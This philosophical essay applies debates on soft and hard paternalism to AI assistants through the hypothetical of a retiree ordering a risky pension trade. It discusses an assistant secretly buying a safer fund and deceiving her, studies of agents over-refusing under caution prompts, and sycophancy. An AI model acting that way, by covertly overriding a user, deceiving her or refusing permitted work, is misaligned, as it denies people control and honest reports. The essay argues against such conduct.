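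The argument about ignorance concerns motorcyclists. Feinberg would not make an informed rider wear a helmet, but he would make all riders take a safety course before deciding. If a rider doesn't want to take the course, Hanna thinks the soft paternalist has two options. He can say that the course is in her interest regardless of what she wants, which is a hard paternalist's reason. Or he can admit that the course restricts her liberty to decide how much to know before she chooses, in which case he should oppose it.

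This argument works against Feinberg's course but not, I think, against his distinction. The course is defensible while nobody knows which riders are ignorant, because it burdens the informed ones only slightly. But a rider may calmly say that she knows motorcycles kill people and would rather not hear the details. She has then chosen to run a risk without knowing its exact size, much as a patient may ask a surgeon to operate without describing the risks. A consistent soft paternalist should let her skip the course.

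Hanna's argument about impairment is harder to answer. He points out that people who decide to smoke nearly always deliberate imperfectly or fail to give their own values their proper weight. If such failings are enough to justify interference, soft paternalism permits most of what a hard paternalist wants. If they aren't, the soft paternalist has to explain why a few drinks or a bad quarrel is enough. Ignorance at least concerns a specific fact, since the hiker either knows about the hunters or doesn't. But ordinary imprudence shades into impairment, and it is tempting to draw the line wherever the results of the choice become bad enough. A line drawn that way depends on the person's good rather than on whether the choice was voluntary.

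Hanna also rejects the claim that paternalism is insulting. Universities make adult students hand in drafts before the final paper, which suggests that the students can't be trusted to start on time. Laws against injustice suggest that people can't be trusted to be just, yet nobody thinks such laws are disrespectful for that reason. The examples show that distrust alone doesn't make a rule insulting. Cholbi and Groll can reply that a thief has no authority over other people's property, whereas Bob has authority over whether to have a tube in his stomach.

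Cohen finds Hanna's arguments "immensely compelling" if what matters is that people do what they have most reason to do, but he thinks something else may matter. A smoker may not want to die of cancer and may even want to quit, but still prefer a world in which he is free to smoke and suffer the consequences. The smoker may also say that gains in his welfare do not count as reasons for others to interfere with him unless he consents. Cohen thinks this view is reasonable, and that paternalism is objectionable to a person who holds it. He accepts that the view might rule out familiar policies such as compulsory health insurance and retirement saving, at least if they rest on paternalistic reasons.

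This is another argument for exclusion, now based on what the smoker himself values. It protects people who value freedom in this way, but many smokers would be grateful if somebody had stopped them at nineteen, and their preference seems no less reasonable. A law has to treat both groups alike. Cohen's smoker can demand an exemption if one is practicable, but it is less clear that he can demand that the law ignore everyone else's health.

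Hanna agrees with Arneson that a person's good is always a reason to intervene and that voluntariness cannot cancel it. He goes further and denies that paternalism is distinctively objectionable. Arneson's case leaves room for a right to self-determination, but Cohen points out that Hanna must deny that an intervention in someone's best interest can wrongly violate her autonomy.

### Whose standard makes a choice mistaken?

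In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe draws a different line, between paternalists who judge a choice by the person's own values and those who judge it by somebody else's. A doctor uses an external standard, for example, if they secretly give blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society regards the patient's religion as mistaken.

The case of Mr. R. illustrates the internal standard. He falls from a horse and will need a wheelchair and a ventilator for life. A few days later, competent and informed, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. But two years earlier he had told his wife that she and their children mattered most to him, and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

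Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify because it protects what the person really values. His distinction also separates the two versions of Arneson's welfarism. The 1989 version is close to Ben-Moshe's internal standard because it relies on a person's own preferences after ideal reflection. The later version allows an external standard.

The evidence for an internal standard can be weak, as Ben-Moshe acknowledges. Mr. R. made his promise to his wife when he could walk, and living on a ventilator may have taught him something he could not have known then. A soft paternalist would side with the intern in the first days anyway, because shock and grief are reasons to wait. If Mr. R. asks again a year later, in the same words and with no sign of distress, the intern may still be right about what he valued most when he was well, but on Groll's view the decision is not hers.

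## AI assistants and informed users, 2025 and 2026

Ruth is sixty-one and plans to retire in four years. She tells her AI assistant, which has access to her accounts, to sell the funds in her pension and put the whole £200,000 into the shares of one small battery company. She knows that the share price has halved twice in three years and could halve again, and that she wouldn't have time to earn the money back. She has been thinking about this for months. Nobody depends on her income, and she owns her home and will get a state pension, so she won't need public support whatever happens to the shares.

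Ruth is an informed user, meaning a competent adult who understands the risks and still asks an assistant to help with a choice that mainly affects her. Like Arneson's stipulations about the hunters, the details about her home and family leave her own loss as the only reason to stop her. Feinberg and Arneson wrote mainly about laws, so the implications for an assistant drawn here are inferences from their views.

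### Five ways to respond

*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on language models in emotionally sensitive conversations, argues that existing approaches treat the matter as a binary choice between safety and autonomy and leave the responses in between largely unspecified. In Ruth's case there are at least five possible responses:

1. The assistant complies and buys the shares.
2. It warns her and then buys them.
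3. It pauses until she confirms the order.
4. It declines to help and tells her so.
5. It secretly buys something safer and lets her believe that she owns the shares.

The assistant doesn't override Ruth by complying or by warning her. It might point out that a fund holding many companies would probably offer a similar return with much less risk, and she is free to ignore the advice. But the warning has to be honest. If the assistant told her the company was about to collapse just to frighten her off, it would be acting like the mother in Cholbi's example who exaggerates the dangers of drink.

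*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a similar case. A user wants to share recordings of her brain activity with a company that her assistant considers untrustworthy, and she has consciously decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. The paper suggests that the assistant should warn her or propose a less invasive option instead of blocking the request. It calls this soft paternalism because the means are gentle, but in Feinberg's terms it isn't paternalism, because the user still decides.

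If the assistant asks Ruth whether she really means the whole pension, it interferes only slightly, because she can answer in three seconds. A two-day wait interferes more, because the price may move in the meantime. Feinberg would allow either while there was real doubt about whether her choice was voluntary enough. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, counts seeking confirmation as a way of preserving autonomy and awareness of irreversibility as a way of avoiding harm. The assistant's first question serves both purposes, but asking a third time would just wear Ruth down.

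Declining is harder to classify. Feinberg's personal sovereignty gives people a right against interference, but not a right to anyone's help. In his example, a woman who wants to be sterilized still has to find a willing surgeon. Ruth can log in to her pension provider's website and place the order herself, so a refusal delays her by perhaps ten minutes. The assistant would come much closer to blocking her if it were her only way into the account, or if it cancelled the order she had placed by hand. On Shiffrin's account, even a refusal that blocks nothing may be disrespectful if the assistant refuses because its developer trusts the assistant's judgement about Ruth's affairs more than hers.

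The secret purchase overrides her completely. She can't dispute the decision, correct a mistake in it or take her business elsewhere, because she doesn't know that anyone has made it.

| Response | Does it override Ruth? | Hard antipaternalism | Soft paternalism | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | No | Permits it | Permits it if her choice is voluntary enough | Permits it unless stopping her would do enough good |
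| Warn and comply | No | Permits it | Permits it if her choice is voluntary enough | Permits it unless stopping her would do enough good |
| Pause for confirmation | Briefly | Permits a question but not an enforced wait | Permits it while there is doubt about voluntariness | Permits it if the delay is likely to help her |
| Decline openly | Not while she can easily place the order herself | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |
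| Secretly buy something else | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it once her choice is voluntary enough | Permits it only if the gain exceeds a very high cost |

The three positions differ less about assistants than about laws, because an assistant can refuse to take part in Ruth's plan without preventing it. But a refusal can be permissible without being a good way to treat her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that assistants should act as fiduciaries, who, like trustees, must serve somebody else's interests. One of its examples is a user who asks for tips on the best vape. Under the proposal, the assistant could refuse egregious acts, such as illegal or highly unethical ones, but could still give information that might harm the user, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority.

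Ruth's order is legal and wrongs nobody, so by analogy the assistant should advise her and then help. The analogy is imperfect because buying the shares involves the assistant more directly in the harm than telling her about them would. The paper acknowledges that the harms a fiduciary ought to prevent are hard to separate from other risks.

### What developers' documents ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage most relevant to Ruth.

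OpenAI criticises models that only follow instructions literally. But it warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces her judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how she might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If she is about to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that she may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

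Arneson's 1989 account of welfare also relied on what a person would prefer after informed reflection, but OpenAI wants its models to estimate this only to help that person reflect. The rule therefore resembles Groll's view that Bob's refusal settles the matter. In Ruth's case, the rule supports a warning, perhaps a question, and then the purchase. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since waiting until morning does little harm. Ruth's case is harder because much more is at stake.

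The rules for agents, models that act for people, count more clearly against the secret purchase. In the *Model Release Notes* for September 2025, OpenAI compares the model to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the 2026 version in which the model books a business trip to London with a limit of $4,000 and a day to arrange everything. The model may never exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. An assistant that replaced Ruth's shares with a safer fund would break this rule, however good the fund was.

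Under the 2025 release notes, models should also minimise irreversible actions. Mowshowitz reports that the new version moves the rule about side effects to a level where users can override it. A user who clearly wants to take an irreversible step can therefore tell the model to go ahead. This would cover Ruth's order, since she can sell the shares next week but may not get her money back.

In a September 2025 statement about teenagers' safety, OpenAI described its approach to adults as "Treat our adult users like adults". It explained this as extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". This principle is close to Mill's if only harm to other people counts, but it allows a great deal of hard paternalism if harm to a consenting adult counts as well.

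Other statements suggest that OpenAI does take some harm to users into account. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, listed among its goals preventing models from causing serious harm "to users or others". OpenAI also wrote in the September statement that its model should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. Feinberg could accept this default, because it is hard to establish in a chat that someone's wish to die is voluntary enough. The default is a poor guide to Ruth's case, where the loss would be bad but she would survive it.

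Anthropic published its constitution for its assistant Claude on 21 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In a post about the document, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to rigid rules, and reserves hard constraints for some especially high-stakes behaviour. An assistant that uses judgement can consider facts the rules don't cover, such as Ruth's house. But a user can't easily predict what the assistant will do, and is protected only if its judgement is good.

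Mowshowitz quotes a passage on refusals from the constitution in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't helping, and it should never pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. It need not give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The passage therefore allows an open refusal but not the secret purchase.

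Keeping the reasons for a refusal private has a drawback when the refusal is paternalistic, which is why Pope wanted hard paternalists to state theirs. If Claude declined Ruth's order without explanation, she couldn't tell whether the reason was her own good, a financial regulation or Anthropic's fear of a lawsuit. She could dispute a judgment about her own good only if she knew Claude had made one.

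### What the models do

A published document doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers against the developers' own specifications, found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. It also notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the specification. A sycophantic assistant would be worse for Ruth than one that simply complied, because it might praise her plan and leave her more confident than the facts justify.

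*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how models respond when a user asks them to make an important life decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and says she will act on the answer. The benchmark counts handing the decision back as supporting her agency. Models consistently handed it back in early trials, so the designers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

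If Sunstein is right that some people would rather not choose, it isn't obvious that handing a decision back to them is respectful. A model that passes this test might also still overrule Ruth, who has already decided. Refusing to choose for someone and carrying out her choice both leave the decision with her, but the first may be much easier for a cautious model because it requires no action.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested agents that had to decide whether to act or hold off. In one comparison, seven cases involved a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve documents for a court case. The agents saw either an explicit warning about the risk or a plain description of the same facts.

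| Model | Held off after an explicit warning | Held off after a factual description |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| gemini-3-flash | 43% | 14% |

Seven cases is a very small sample. Only the difference for deepseek-v4-pro was statistically significant, and the effect didn't appear consistently in a second setting. A larger comparison of 51 cases tested prompts that told agents to put caution first. With these prompts, gemini-3-flash held off unnecessarily in 86.3 per cent of cases, up from 9.8 per cent.

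A litigation hold protects other people's legal interests, so the study doesn't show how agents treat someone who is risking only her own money. But if they are equally sensitive to wording in Ruth's case, an assistant might refuse her trade because she wrote that the shares could wipe out her pension, even though she wrote it to show that she understands the risk. Another user who had never considered that risk might ask for the same trade in cheerful language and get it. The assistant would then be stopping the informed user and helping the ignorant one, which is the opposite of what a soft paternalist wants.

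### From a law to an assistant

An assistant can't condemn or punish people as the criminal law does. If it asks Ruth an extra question or makes her place the order herself, it takes a little of her time, which is something like a very small version of the taxes Feinberg accepted. His objection to criminalising her plan therefore doesn't apply to these responses. It may apply to blocking her account, which isn't a punishment but does take away her control of her property.

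An assistant is less able than Feinberg's officials to tell whether a choice is voluntary. The ranger at the trailhead can smell beer on the hiker's breath and see that she has been crying. Ruth's assistant has only her messages and perhaps some of her history. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for assistants with humanlike manners, points out that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly. A user who has gradually handed her judgement over to an assistant may be entirely satisfied. So Ruth's saying that she is sure isn't enough. The paper recommends looking at how she reached her decision, including whether she had real alternatives and whether her reasons were her own.

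This suggests better questions than "Are you sure?" The assistant could ask Ruth how she heard about the company. If a stranger messaged her about it this morning, she may be the target of a fraud, and a soft paternalist has a good reason to pause. If she has been reading its accounts since spring, that reason mostly disappears.

The assistant still can't be certain that Ruth's choice is voluntary, which creates a difficulty for soft paternalism. Under the rule about errors, even a small chance that a choice isn't voluntary justifies interference if the possible harm is large. Ruth's answers may never make that chance small enough, so the rule might seem to require the assistant to refuse her permanently. But refusal would prevent only some of the harm, because Ruth can place the order on the website herself. If nine out of ten refused users do that, refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm.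 A short pause to ask good questions may prevent more, since it can change the minds of people who have made a mistake.

One policy can also reach millions of users, both good and bad choosers, which strengthens Arneson's argument from fairness. A good question takes a prudent investor a few seconds to answer and might save a rash investor's pension, so even someone who gives the worse off only a little priority should favor asking it. Unlike a ban on risky shares, the question takes no option away from a woman on low wages who has worked out how much she can afford to lose.

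The harm from mistakes also grows with the number of users. If a million people a year give orders like Ruth's and the assistant misjudges one in twenty, it will get 50,000 wrong. Ten thousand human brokers with the same error rate would get as many wrong, but they would make different mistakes, and a client could ask another broker. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake about the same kind of person, such as someone whose religion or family history gives her an unusual reason to take the risk.

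A developer could try to reduce these mistakes by using each person's history to sort good choosers from bad ones. The assistant would then ask Ruth three questions because she once lost money on a cryptocurrency, while letting her careful brother trade freely. This might help the people who most need it, but it would bring back the objection about disrespect in a stronger form. Jansen and Wall could say that a general rule singles nobody out, but that defense would not cover a policy based on Ruth's record, which implies a judgment about her in particular.

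Unlike a legislature, a company that restricts people doesn't have to publish its rules or face elections. It also has its own interests in the outcome. It may want to avoid lawsuits, keep a user on its product or earn a commission by steering her to a safer fund. *Situating Vulnerability* describes pressure that comes "under the guise of care or expertise", so that a user doesn't notice anyone has influenced her. A company that could overrule users for their own good would have a good excuse for such pressure.

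Publishing its policy makes a company somewhat more accountable. In a post explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Users can also switch assistants, which is much easier than emigrating to escape a law. But if Ruth's assistant has years of her records and access to her bank, switching may take her a weekend, and it won't help if competing assistants refuse the same orders. Switching may also defeat the purpose of the restriction, since a determined gambler has the most reason to look for an assistant without it.

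### When the gain would justify an override

Arneson's view gives no general permission to overrule users. Whether Ruth's good outweighs her choice depends on how well the assistant can judge her good and how much the interference costs. The condition below is a reconstruction that puts this in numbers. Let

- *r* be the chance that overriding her really would be better for her, leaving aside the cost of the override itself,
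- *G* be what she gains if it is,
- *L* be what she loses if it isn't, and
- *C* be the cost to autonomy and trust, which arises in either case.

The expected benefit is *rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*, and an override is justified only if this is greater than *C*. This means that *r* must be greater than (*C* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). Some invented figures illustrate the condition:

| Interference | *G* | *L* | *C* | *r* must be above |
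|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the order for a day | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Openly block the purchase | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Secretly buy a safer fund | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.97 |

The delay does less good because many users will buy the shares anyway when it ends. It also has to meet a much lower standard, since a mistake does little harm. The secret purchase could do as much good as the open block, but the assistant has to be almost certain that it is right.

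How high *r* can be for Ruth depends partly on what she wants. The assistant can't know whether the battery company will fail, but it can know that putting a whole pension into one share is usually a bad way to provide for old age. If Ruth wants a comfortable retirement, the assistant may be fairly confident that she is making a mistake. It should be less confident if she says she could live modestly on the state pension and would gladly accept that for a small chance of buying a vineyard. It would then need to know how much a vineyard is worth to her, which is the kind of question Feinberg thought outsiders were worst at answering. Arneson's later view of wellbeing allows him to say that the vineyard isn't worth it even if Ruth thinks it is, but he would still need a reason to trust software to recognise such cases.

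*C* also includes losses to other users. Suppose an assistant secretly rescues one user in a thousand, for a net gain of 20, and the others find out. If each of the other 999 loses only 0.05 because she can no longer believe what her assistant tells her about her money, the total loss is about 50. People who stop trusting an assistant may also stop telling it the facts it needs to judge their interests, so *r* would fall. A hard paternalist therefore has a strong reason to accept a rule against secret overrides, even if he can imagine a case where one would do good.

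*Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing. In response to the charge of paternalism, it says that users should opt in and be able to reverse their choice, and that the system should be transparent. It concedes that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels still steer people. On the reconstruction above, opting in helps by lowering *C*, since Ruth has agreed to the interference, and by raising *r*, since she has told the assistant what she considers a mistake.

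Suppose that in January Ruth, like Odysseus, had told her assistant never to let her put more than a tenth of her pension into one company, whatever she said later. In a lower-stakes example from OpenAI's Spec, a user asks the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model asks whether she wants to make an exception and places the order if she says yes. Clubic reports that the model shouldn't question her at all if she asks for cupcakes for her child's class.

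Under the same rule, Ruth could cancel her January instruction in October with one sentence. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, at least by making the override considerably harder. Feinberg would have little reason to object, since he held people to the loan contracts they had signed when young. The developer could offer a setting that takes two weeks to cancel. If Ruth chose it in January and asked for the battery shares in October, the assistant could make her wait without claiming to know better than she did, and she could still buy them in November.
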